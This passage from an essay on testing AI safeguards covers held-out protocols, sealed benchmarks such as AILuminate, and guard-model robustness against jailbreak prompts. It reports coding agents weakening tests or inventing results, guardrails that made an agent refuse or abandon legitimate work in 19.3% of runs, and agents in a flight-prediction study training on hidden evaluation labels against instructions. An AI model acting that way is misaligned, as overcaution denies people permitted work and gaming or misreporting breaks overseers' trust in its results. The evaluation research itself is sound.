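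*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates this problem with a screening check for lenders. The check flags or clears alerts about people and companies, based on why a name appears on a watchlist or in the news and the size of any ownership stake. Partway through the simulation, a regulator reinterprets the rule, and the old check starts flagging too many harmless cases. A program then proposes changes to correct the check.

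An analyst reviews every flagged case in the simulation but only 5% of the cleared ones, so almost every false positive is visible to the tuning program, while most missed cases are not. A similar imbalance is common with safeguards for AI agents. Users complain when a safeguard blocks their work, but a missed attack may go unnoticed.

Without an acceptance gate, the program kept any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. It accepted 550 changes over 90 runs, and 309 of those changes increased the error rate on separate cases with complete labels. In 49 runs, the final check missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of ten runs, the program reduced false positives largely by making the check stop flagging cases. The check's false-positive rate was 2.0%, the same as that of a correctly updated check, but it missed an average of 79.7% of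 the cases it should have flagged.

Akhtyamov's gate tests each change on past cases with complete labels. A change passes only if it produces a statistically clear reduction in the kind of error that prompted it and makes at most 0.5% of previously correct verdicts wrong. One proposal would have stopped the check from flagging people on official lists. It would have removed 287 false positives but turned 864 of 6,696 correct verdicts into errors, so the gate rejected it.

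With the gate, the program accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none increased the error rate on the separate cases. Akhtyamov calls the absence of increases weak evidence, because the separate cases come from the same simulated data as the gate's cases and are labeled by the same rule. The comparison with the ungated runs is more informative. In all 90 gated runs, the final check missed no more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

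For the largest change of rule, the gate also rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and half the runs never recovered. Random errors in the simulation had made the repair appear to break slightly more cases than the limit allowed. Raising the limit from 0.5% to 1% solved the problem without letting any harmful change through. A safeguard's author would struggle to set such a limit for a category with 50 cases, since a single broken case is already 2%.

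The gate also depended on up-to-date labels. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old interpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposed changes, including the correct ones. An author whose policy changes has to relabel her cases before an agent can safely tune the rules.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an automatically tuned safeguard, but its data are artificial and it used no language model. The program chose edits at random from a list that included the correct repair. A language model might find good repairs faster, but it could also write harmful edits that weren't on the list.

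### Rules written after an incident

In *AIR*, the system that learns from harmful incidents, a language model writes each rule in plain English, based on the agent's plan, the action the agent took and a description of what went wrong. Before each later step, the system checks the agent's plan against these rules and stops the action if one matches.

In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The new rule blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders. It isn't limited to that file or those exact folders, so it should cover more than the original incident. It could still miss an agent copying a confidential report from one user's folder to a public one, and it could stop an agent from copying a harmless settings file.

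The paper reports success rates above 95% at preventing repeat incidents across three types of agent. It also tests whether a model can write the rules that detect incidents, starting from a general description of what to prevent. These rules can be nearly as effective as rules written by developers. But similar average results don't guarantee that each rule generalises well. Like a person, a model that sees one incident can mistake an accidental detail for the cause.

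In the paper's procedure, a new rule takes effect without being tested on harmless plans. A developer could add this test by running each new rule on a log of plans that caused no harm and counting how many it would have blocked.

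## What each held-out protocol guarantees

Authors use "held-out" for tests that guarantee very different things. One author sets aside some of her own cases at random, while another sends her finished rules to a stranger, who runs them on cases she will never see. The table lists six protocols, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a sentence that a paper following it could truthfully include.

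| Protocol | Error it removes | Error it leaves | What the paper may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of cases | Fitting the exact wording of development cases | Fitting templates that both sides share; design bias | "The rules got X% right on cases drawn at random from the pool we developed them on." |
| Split by task, template or source | Credit for recognising variants of development cases | Anything the groups have in common; design bias | "The rules got X% right on templates we did not use to write them." |
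| Frozen safeguard, tested once | Overfitting through patches and repeated runs | Whatever the split leaves; design bias | "We froze the rules before the test, and X% is the first score." |
| Fresh batch for each version | The same, for every version | Similarity between batches; design bias | "Version 4 got X% right on a batch that had no influence on it." |
| Later-dated cases | Exposure before the freeze that the author doesn't know about | The author's selection and labels | "We froze the rules in March, and they got X% right on actions from July." |
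| Sealed set run by someone else, few queries | Undisclosed looks and repeated runs | Design bias, if the author supplied the cases; otherwise the holder's own blind spots | "An outside group ran our frozen rules once, on cases we have never seen, and reported X%." |

Chance still affects the results under every protocol. Design bias also remains if the author supplies the cases, however she splits them.

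Authors can combine protocols, and usually should, because splitting determines which cases to hold out and freezing determines how the author may use them. An author who holds out whole templates but then patches the method to fix failures on them loses most of the benefit of the split.

### Why a random split leaks

Suppose an author writes 40 templates for dangerous commands, such as `curl -T [file] [address]`, which uploads a file to a web address. She fills in each template five times with different details to make 200 cases. She holds out 40 of them at random and writes her rules from the other 160.

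Almost every held-out case now has a near-copy among the cases she worked from. The chance that the other four cases from its template were all held out too is about 1 in 770. If her rules handle every template she has read but only half of those she hasn't, she is almost certain to score 100%. If she instead holds out eight whole templates, which is also 40 cases, she can expect to score about 50%.

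Both scores may differ from accuracy in real use. If half of the dangerous commands from real agents follow templates she has read, her rules will catch about 75% of the dangerous commands. The random split measures how well her rules catch dangers she has anticipated. The template split is closer to a test of new dangers, although she also invented the held-out templates.

Variants of one template tend to pass or fail together, so with only eight templates the 50% has a standard error of about 18 points, compared with 8 points for 40 unrelated cases. An author who splits by template should also calculate her margin of error from the number of templates.

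### A split by task

*AgentGuard* turns records of past failures into written guidance for coding agents. Its researchers had 642 recorded failures from 382 tasks. They used a grouped split, dividing the tasks rather than the failures, because a random split of the failures would have put some tasks on both sides. They wrote 15 guardrails from 461 failures in 282 tasks and held out the other 100 tasks.

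Under one guardrail, the agent must not weaken a failing software test unless the task calls for it. To test the guardrails on new tasks, the researchers ran each held-out task three times with them and three times without. With the guardrails, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as an unauthorised change or an invented result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The guardrails also made the agent too cautious. It refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the runs with guardrails and in none of the runs without them.

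The researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because three runs of one task are not independent. With 95% confidence, the guardrails reduced the share of abnormal runs by 33 to 52 percentage points.

No guardrail came from a held-out task, but the held-out tasks resemble the others. Every run used the same software project, Click. All the tasks came from ABTest, a collection the same researchers helped build, and each contains a deliberate trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Holding out a whole project or a whole type of trap would have been a harder test.

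A held-out split also doesn't prevent bias in how people score the runs. Three reviewers judged all 600 runs independently and agreed closely, but they could see from the records which runs had used the guardrails. The result is still good evidence that the guidance helps this agent with new tasks of this kind in this project, but the abstract's conclusion about coding agents in general needs tests on other projects.

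### "Out-of-domain" cases from the same templates

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check whether an agent's action breaks a company's policy. They generated training data from 698 simulated workplaces, each with its own database and tools, and tested the guard on 254 others. They call 187 of these "in-domain" and 67 "out-of-domain".

The second label, "out-of-domain", depends only on the workplace's name, although it suggests a new kind of data. The researchers removed the number at the end of each name and called a workplace out-of-domain if the rest of its name didn't occur in the training pool. They acknowledge that different names don't guarantee different subjects.

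Both test sets also use the same ten policy families as the training data. For example, the template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" might become a $500 limit on transfers in training and a limit on refunds in the test. A guard that has learned to compare an amount with a limit will handle both, but neither test set can show how it would handle a type of policy that wasn't in its training data.

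Comparing the wording of test and training requests doesn't reveal whether the rules behind them share a structure. A rule about refunds can have the same structure as a rule about transfers but use different words. Shang and colleagues found that no test request exactly repeated a training request, and that most had little wording in common with even the closest one, but the rules could still overlap in structure.

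They also tried the guard on two outside benchmarks, VIOLA and PolicyGuardBench. The table compares the model before and after training.

| Test | Violations let through | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 19.6% → 8.2% | 3.6% → 7.5% |
| Out-of-domain | 17.1% → 7.9% | 2.0% → 5.9% |
| VIOLA | 27.1% → 18.8% | 61.1% → 66.7% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 9.9% → 9.9% | 9.0% → 8.6% |

The in-domain and out-of-domain results are almost the same, which could mean that the guard generalises well or that the two sets hardly differ. The smaller gains on the outside benchmarks suggest that part of the improvement is specific to the templates, but neither benchmark is conclusive. On PolicyGuardBench, the untrained model already caught almost every violation that the supplied information revealed, so training had little left to improve. VIOLA contains only 18 harmless records, so the change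 from 61.1% to 66.7% is a single record. The researchers had also used VIOLA's test set while writing the program that converts its records for the guard.

Shang and colleagues say in their limitations that the two main test sets don't show that their method generalises to new types of policy or new deployments. They could test whether it generalises to new types of policy with their existing data, by training on eight policy families and holding out the other two.

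### One test, and who has seen the cases

When an author freezes a safeguard to test it once, the first run may crash or the scoring program may have a bug. She can fix the scoring program and run the test again, as long as she leaves the safeguard unchanged and reports what happened.

Correcting labels is riskier. Suppose the frozen rules get 170 of 200 cases right. The author rereads the 30 failures and decides six of the labels were wrong, which raises the score from 85% to 88%. She may be right about all six, but she hasn't checked the labels of the 170 passes, where a correction would lower the score. It would be fairer for someone to review all 200 labels without seeing the verdicts. If she can't arrange that, she can publish both scores.

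She also has to consider everyone who had access to the cases. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked AI coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The agents could compare their versions on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006. The researchers then scored the finished programs on a million other flights from that year that no agent had seen.

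After scoring all the runs on the million flights, the researchers decided to work out how much a team would gain by running an agent three times and keeping the program that did best on the 100,000 flights. They write that the holdout was hidden from the agents "but not from us", and they call the analysis retrospective. A table in the paper lists which results they had planned and which they added afterwards.

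This exposure probably did little harm, because a simple policy is unlikely to do well on a million flights by luck. Similar exposure could do more harm when a safeguard is tested on 200 cases. If the safeguard's author hides the cases from her coding agent but reads the failures herself and suggests what the agent should try next, the cases still influence the rules through her.

### A fresh batch for each version

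An author who wants to keep improving her safeguard can test version 1 on batch A, read the failures, and use them to write version 2. Batch A is then development data, so she tests version 2 on batch B. She can also run version 1 on batch B for comparison. The next table shows an invented example with 200 cases in each batch.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 85% | 84% |
| Version 2 | 100% | 89% |

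She can report 85% for version 1 and 89% for version 2, but not the 100%. If the patches broke nothing, they fixed 10 of version 1's 32 failures on batch B.

The weak point is how batch B is written. If the author writes it after patching, she knows what the new rules catch and may drift towards those cases. If she writes it before patching, she may remember it while she patches. Somebody else can avoid both problems by writing all batches before the first test and withholding the later ones from her. That person should also keep all variants of a template in one batch, or batch B will contain near-copies of the failures in batch A.

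### Later-dated cases

A later-dated case records something that happened after the freeze, such as an action that a real agent proposed in July when the rules were frozen in March. A case that the author made up in July doesn't qualify. Real later events protect against exposure the author can't know about, such as a guard model having seen an older public benchmark during training. They also test whether the safeguard still works as tools and habits change.

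Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their agents' programs this way on a million flights from 2007, which they had not used in any earlier analysis. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

| | 2006 holdout | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the starting program | 0.7148 | 0.7175 |
| Average gain from the agents' changes | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Extra gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
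| Programs worse than the starting one, out of 446 | 0 | 33 |

Only a third of the improvement carried over to the 2007 flights. The starting program did slightly better on the 2007 flights than on the 2006 flights, so 2007 wasn't a harder year. Each set had a million flights, so chance can't explain the loss, and the agents couldn't have overfitted the 2006 holdout because they never saw it. They had apparently tuned their programs to some feature of the 2006 data that the holdout shared. The researchers didn't investigate what it was.

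An author who takes her development and held-out cases from the same month of agent records runs the same risk, although she can't use the flight data to estimate how much performance a safeguard would lose. Using later records from real agents also reduces design bias, but she still decides which records to include and how to label them.

### A sealed set: AILuminate

Under the strictest protocol, another organisation keeps the cases, runs the frozen safeguard and returns only a score. Readers don't have to rely on the author's word that she never looked at the cases or ran them twice. A written rule may not be enough when AI agents do the tuning. In one part of the flight study, agents in five of 312 runs trained on the labelled evaluation flights, against their instructions. Those runs scored between 0.786 and 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. Ariño de la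 Rubia and Pafka recommend putting the labels behind a scoring interface, where agents can't read them.

MLCommons (2026), a nonprofit that produces industry benchmarks, keeps part of its AILuminate safety benchmark hidden. AILuminate tests how chat systems respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories. It doesn't judge individual agent actions, but a safeguard benchmark could copy its arrangements. Its first version has 24,000 human-written prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. The levels of testing below come from MLCommons' *Technical Users* and terms of use.

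| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source | First in-house tests |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open-source | Repeated in-house tuning |
| Online practice | About half of the full set, chosen at random | Private | Preparation; internal use only |
| Official | 12,000 secret prompts | Private | Results that MLCommons allows under its name |

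Developers can tune freely on the practice prompts without using up the official ones. The online practice test needs more care because it uses the same evaluator as the official test, and MLCommons describes it as a very close approximation to that test. A developer who ran it repeatedly could learn what the evaluator tends to accept.

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the same suppliers wrote the practice and official prompts, producing more than twice as many as one test needs, and MLCommons then divided them. A developer who tunes on one half therefore also learns the style and coverage of the other. A good official score is strong evidence that the system didn't memorise the official prompts, but weaker evidence that it would do well on prompts from other writers. Still, MLCommons didn't design either half around one developer's safeguard.

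Hidden prompts also become less useful over time. MLCommons keeps some in reserve, and during 2026 it is building a system to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer separate safer systems from less safe ones. After each change, the system will check the balance across the 12 categories. MLCommons cites a longevity score of 75 out of 100 for AILuminate from BenchRisk, a rating scheme it calls independent. The median among 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons expects that AILuminate "will still degrade over time".

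Test prompts are hardest to keep secret from the company whose model is being tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that evaluators usually send their prompts to the company's servers, which could record them. The usual protection is a contract or a promise that the company won't keep them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google DeepMind tried with MLCommons and other groups. The model runs on the prompts inside a sealed computing environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in one of the two evaluations,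 the evaluation institute AVERI ran unreleased MLCommons prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of that run. The environment ran in Google's cloud, so the guarantee depends on hardware checks that let both sides confirm which code was running.

A developer with a rule-based safeguard doesn't need any of this, because she can send her frozen rules to an evaluator, who runs them on his own computer. But if her safeguard calls a commercial language model, the model's provider will receive the cases.

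### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct errors in a sealed test set because they can't read the cases. In the VeriWeave study, two annotators rejected 30 of the authors' 150 labels, which they could do only because they had the scenarios. Similar mistakes in a sealed set might distort scores for years. A developer who receives only a score can't tell a real failure from a wrong label, and researchers can't test a new safeguard without help from whoever holds the set.

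Truong and colleagues also warn about conflicts of interest, since an organisation that builds a private benchmark and sells evaluations or advice might shape the test to suit its clients. Companies can also influence a benchmark through its working group. AILuminate's working group has included people from Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. They know the subject well, but their employers build the kind of models AILuminate tests.

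As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping the prompts and answer keys private while publishing what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. MLCommons takes a similar position. Readers can then criticise the specification, but they can't check whether the prompts follow it. Whoever holds the prompts could let outside reviewers check a random sample in confidence and publish each batch after retiring it.

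### A log that others can check

Readers can't tell from a score which protocol the author followed, but she can show them with an exposure log, which records who saw which cases and what they changed as a result. The log entries below are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Freeze date and hash | Version 1.0, 3 March, `9f2c41…` |
| When and how somebody wrote each case | Case 117, 10 March, by a colleague, from template 14 |
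| Who saw it, and when | Second labeller, 12 March; rule author and her coding assistant, 20 March |
| Pre-patch score | 170 of 200 on the first run, 19 March |
| Each patch and the case that prompted it | Patch 8, 21 March: block uploads of key files; case 117 |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. If the author posts the hash on the day she freezes her rules, readers can later confirm that the rules she publishes are the ones she froze. She should post it somewhere that records the date independently, because she can alter the dates on her own files. If she also posts a hash of the held-out cases before the test, readers can confirm that she didn't drop inconvenient cases afterwards.

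A hash can't prove that the researcher hadn't read the held-out cases. Unless someone else held the set, readers have to rely on her own record of who saw the cases, which should include any AI assistants that read them.

Some projects keep or plan to keep parts of such a log. *AgentGuard* links every guardrail to the failures that led to it, and MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why it belongs in the benchmark.

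For readers who have the log, the score to use is the pre-patch score on all 200 cases, which is 85% in the example. Removing the cases that prompted patches and recalculating the score from the rest would be a mistake, because the patches came from the 30 failures. The remaining 170 cases are exactly the ones that the frozen rules got right, so any safeguard scored this way would get 100%.

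## What independent replication can and cannot show

An author who has followed a strict protocol still asks readers to trust her cases, labels and log. Outsiders can check her work in four ways, and the phrase "independently replicated" in a paper may refer to any of them.

| Check | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the author's code on her cases | Missing files, scoring bugs, results that change between runs | Overfitting, wrong labels, design bias |
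| Relabel her cases | Wrong or one-sided labels | Overfitting; dangers she never thought of |
| Test the unchanged safeguard on outsiders' new cases | Overfitting and design bias, mixed together | Which of them caused a drop, and whether the new cases are simply harder |
| Compare many safeguards on an outsider's benchmark | Whether a claimed lead over competitors survives | The outsider's own design bias; exposure, if the cases were already public |

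An outsider who ran Yang's published rules on the 630 cases of the second set could find out whether the right score is 96.7% or 95.4%. This would not show whether the rules are overfitted, because a rule that Yang wrote to fix a case will also fix it when someone else runs it.

### Running the code and checking the labels

A safeguard that calls a commercial language model may not give the same verdicts every time, as a fixed rule set should, because the provider can change or withdraw the model. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 86 papers on language models from two conferences held in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and came with code or data, but only five of those were fit to reproduce. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, though two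 seemed partly reproducible. These results suggest that publishing the code is often not enough, though five studies from a neighbouring field can't establish a failure rate for safeguards.

Outsiders can relabel cases without running the safeguard. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine published safety datasets under a single list of 15 kinds of harm. Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation independently. The models agreed completely on 20,133, and people decided the other 12,327.

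The 38% includes disputes over the kind of harm as well as over whether a conversation was harmful. Many may have been about the kind, so the figure isn't the share of wrong labels in the original datasets. But a benchmark that scores each kind of harm separately depends on those decisions. In the VeriWeave study, relabeling 30 of 150 cases changed the winner.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

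Testing a safeguard on new cases is more demanding than repeating the original test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, about 6.5 percentage points.

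Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. By the counts in the paper's error analysis, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allows everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

The share of harmful prompts each guard caught is a fairer comparison. The paper doesn't give this share separately for the two sets, but its other figures narrow it down. The last column gives a range for the new prompts because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten harmless ones each guard got right.

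| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | about 90% → 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | about 82% → 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | about 50% → 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | about 22% → 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard falls just as steeply on this measure. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears because the model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

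A small gap between a guard model's scores on the two sets doesn't show that the guard is accurate, because random guessing would score about 50% on both and have no gap. Young argues that generalisation ability should be the primary measure of a guard model and ranks the guards by the size of their gaps. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B came fairly close to random guessing, catching about half of the harmful prompts in each set and misjudging a third of the harmless ones overall. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but ten harmless prompts are too few to show how many false alarms a deployer would get.

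Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score also depends on how the test treats unclear answers. According to the paper, it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed only 12.5%. The other 38% were presumably answers that the scoring program couldn't parse as a verdict. In about 11% of its responses, the guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A deployer who blocks every request without a clear verdict would find this guard much safer, and probably more annoying, than you'd expect from its score.

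### Four explanations for one fall

Overfitting is one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's fall. Its developers may have compared many versions on public prompts like these and kept the one that did best. Another possible reason is contamination, meaning that the prompts, or close copies, were in its training data. Young suspects contamination but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it.

The new prompts may also be harder, because they mostly avoid openly harmful language and place the request in an ordinary professional setting. The public prompts vary widely in difficulty. Averaged over all ten guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a well-known set of plainly worded requests, but 55% to 57% for two public collections of jailbreaks. The type of prompt can therefore make a large difference even when the guards could have been exposed to all of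 the prompts.

Finally, a guard's policy may conflict with the labels. One of the new prompts shown in the paper asks which security measures protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The expected answer is to refuse, but someone who trains office staff might well ask this. A guard that allows it may be following its developer's policy correctly. The annotators of the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89, but their agreement doesn't show that the guards' developers would label the prompts the same way.

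Cases of matched difficulty would separate some of these explanations. For each public prompt, the researcher would write a new one that concerns the same kind of harm, is equally direct and follows the same labelling rule. Reviewers who don't know which prompt is new would check that the two are equally hard. The researcher would also need public prompts in the professional style, each paired with a new one. The table shows invented results for the share of harmful prompts caught.

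| | Openly harmful wording | Professional setting |
|---|---|---|
| Public before the guard's training | 90% | 42% |
| New | 84% | 34% |

Here, novelty accounts for a drop of 6 to 8 points and the professional setting for about 50. Young's comparison resembles comparing only the top-left and bottom-right figures, which shows a 56-point fall but not how much each factor contributed. If the bottom-left figure were 40% instead, most of the fall would come from novelty.

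A researcher can't distinguish overfitting from contamination with matched cases alone. They would also have to search the training data, or test guards finished before the prompts became public. Matching is difficult too, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet test sets. The reviewers must judge difficulty without seeing the guards' verdicts, since choosing prompts because a guard fails on them would guarantee the drop in scores that the test is supposed to measure.

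Young's new prompts are also author-written, and Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles expected to succeed. Young had no guard model of their own in the comparison, so there was no obvious reason to favour one model over another. But a large fall makes a more striking paper, and a researcher who looks for weaknesses will naturally write prompts that expose them. Young withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, which is a reasonable precaution, but as with a sealed set, outsiders can't check the labels.

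### GuardBench and the company that came first

A benchmark built by people who have no safeguard of their own to promote removes one conflict of interest. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new. It tests guard models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. On its first public leaderboard, IBM's Granite Guardian models took the top three places and six of the top ten. The best Granite Guardian model scored about 86%, and the best guard model from NVIDIA or Meta scored 82%.

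IBM didn't design this test, so the result is better evidence than a win on IBM's own benchmark would be. But 35 of the 40 datasets already existed, and any developer could have trained a guard on them. IBM Research quotes a developer who was pleased with the results on benchmarks the team "hadn't tested them on". The team therefore couldn't have tuned its guards by repeatedly testing them on those benchmarks, but the training data may still have overlapped with them.

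IBM also chose whether to publicize its result, and a company has more reason to write an article when it tops a leaderboard than when it comes tenth. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B came third on GuardBench but seventh of ten in Young's test. The competitors, prompts and scoring all differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only IBM's article would get a flattering picture.

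### BELLS and a one-sentence competitor

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA. BELLS contains 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. In early 2025, CeSIA's researchers used it to test five specialised products that screen prompts for chatbots. They also gave general-purpose language models a one-sentence instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

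The general-purpose models did better than the specialised products. Some of the specialised products flagged a harmful question when it was written as a jailbreak but missed it in plain words. Some also flagged harmless questions written as jailbreaks, such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Every system caught 80% or less of the harmful prompts in at least one category.

CeSIA had no product in the test, but it supplied the winning method. The researchers say they hadn't expected it to win, and a one-sentence prompt leaves little room for tuning. The test still suited that method well, because the researchers prompted the models to make almost exactly the distinction they had used to label the cases, while some of the products were designed for a narrower task. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, detects jailbreaks, but BELLS also tested it on plainly worded harmful questions. The researchers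 reply that a filter in real use has to handle both. That is fair for a company choosing its only filter, but less so for one choosing a jailbreak detector to work alongside other filters.

The overall score is weighted 25% for detecting harmful jailbreaks, 25% for detecting plainly worded harmful prompts, and 50% for avoiding false alarms on plainly worded harmless prompts. It excludes harmless jailbreaks because the researchers consider them ambiguous. If leaving every plain harmless prompt alone earns the full 50%, a product could score 75% by flagging every jailbreak and nothing else. It would miss every plainly worded harmful question and flag even a jailbreak that asks for a hot chocolate recipe. The researchers describe both failures in their article.

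They also found that a vote among three language models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. They call this result preliminary. It comes from a set of 100 prompts, some of them harmless, so the improvement is a handful of prompts at most. Most of the BELLS dataset is private, so outsiders can't check its labels.

### In partnership with a competitor

Some evaluators work with a company whose products they compare. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article by Artificial Analysis, carries the line "In partnership with NVIDIA" at the top. It compares guard models from several developers, including at least four from NVIDIA, on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently.

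The disclosure is useful, but the article doesn't explain what NVIDIA contributed. Readers would want to know who paid for the work, who chose the datasets, and whether NVIDIA saw the results before publication or could have blocked their release.

The way a replication prompts each model can also have a large effect on the results. Artificial Analysis ran NVIDIA's models with NVIDIA's documented templates and most other models in their standard format. IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are designed to take a written policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. This is a sensible approach, but different prompts might have produced different scores. In Young's tests, changing only the prompt template moved the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller version of Google's model, between 48.6% and 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy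 varied by about one point. Artificial Analysis published all of its prompts, so IBM, Google and OpenAI can rerun the test with their own policies.

The Allen Institute for AI built both WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets, and WildGuard, one of the guard models in the comparison. The headline score is an average over the three datasets, so a third of WildGuard's score comes from a test by its own developers. Artificial Analysis names the source of the dataset and of the model but doesn't point out that they are the same.

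None of this shows that NVIDIA or the Allen Institute influenced a result. An evaluator can also depend much more directly on a competitor. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* gives the example of the Guardrails AI Index, a public comparison that Guardrails AI runs and in which its own models are among the top performers in several categories.

### Critics with a method of their own

Researchers who criticise existing benchmarks often build a better one and then propose a safeguard that scores highest on it. Mo and colleagues argue that earlier datasets each cover only part of the risk and define harm inconsistently. Their relabelled collection, GuardZoo, addresses both problems. But the same paper introduces RouteGuard, which sends each conversation to one or more of five specialised guard models and scores highest on GuardZoo.

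As a precaution, the researchers trained the competing guards on GuardZoo as well. They also kept two of the nine sources out of all training. The table shows each guard's macro-F1 for identifying the kinds of harm in a conversation. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 combines recall, the share of true cases the guard finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

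| Guard | Before training on GuardZoo | After training | After training, on the two held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 3.9 | 68.8 | 28.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 40.8 | 69.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 26.6 | 70.5 | 19.2 |
| RouteGuard-8B | – | 71.0 | 30.4 |

If Mo and colleagues had compared RouteGuard only with competitors that weren't trained on GuardZoo, they could have claimed a lead of 30 points. Against trained competitors, the lead is half a point. The rest came from learning GuardZoo's categories and labels, which any of these guards could do. Many papers compare a new safeguard with competitors that weren't trained on the benchmark's categories, so readers can't tell how much of the lead would remain if the competitors were trained on them too.

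All the guards did much worse on the held-out sources. RouteGuard led the best trained competitor there by 1.4 points, or by almost 7 on an average that gives common categories more weight. This is decent evidence that its design helps with unfamiliar material. But the test is only partly independent, because Mo and colleagues relabelled conversations that other people had collected. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because F1 depends on how common each category is, and the held-out sources have a different mix of categories.

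### When the cases and labels both come from outside

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, also built both a benchmark and a guard model. The benchmark simulates conversations with chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The researchers used the chatbots' harmful replies to train the guard model, CompanionGuard. CompanionGuard far outperformed existing guard models on 857 held-out cases from the same benchmark.

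Liao and colleagues then ran CompanionGuard, without further training, on two datasets of real conversations that other researchers had collected and labelled. The only other model they tested there was Llama-Guard-3-8B, which they had trained CompanionGuard from. The table compares the two models' macro-F1 when Llama Guard is given the researchers' own policy.

| Test | CompanionGuard | Llama Guard | Lead |
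|---|---|---|---|
| Own held-out cases | 68.3 | 20.2 | 48.1 |
| AICompanionBench | 41.5 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| CompanionHarm | 19.1 | 17.3 | 1.8 |

CompanionGuard's lead is large on the researchers' own benchmark, moderate on one outside dataset and almost absent on the other. CompanionHarm uses the same 13 categories of harm as the researchers' benchmark, so unfamiliar categories can't explain the difference. Real users may write differently from the language model that played the user in training, or the other team may have applied the categories differently. CompanionGuard got 73.5% of the CompanionHarm verdicts right, but a guard that allowed everything would have got 69.8%.

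Liao and colleagues conclude that the training carries over beyond their synthetic data. The AICompanionBench result supports this, but the CompanionHarm result barely does. The main text gives figures only for AICompanionBench, and the CompanionHarm figures are in an appendix. The outside tests also omit the strongest competitors, including Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model that scored 57.2 on Liao and colleagues' benchmark without this training. It is therefore unknown whether Claude Sonnet 5 would have beaten CompanionGuard on the real conversations.

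Still, this paper is much more informative than one that reports only the result on its own benchmark. Including the two outside datasets changes the claimed lead from 48 points to a range of 2 to 48, and a deployer whose users resemble those in CompanionHarm can see that the guard may hardly help. The researchers could run the missing competitors on the same datasets in a few hours.

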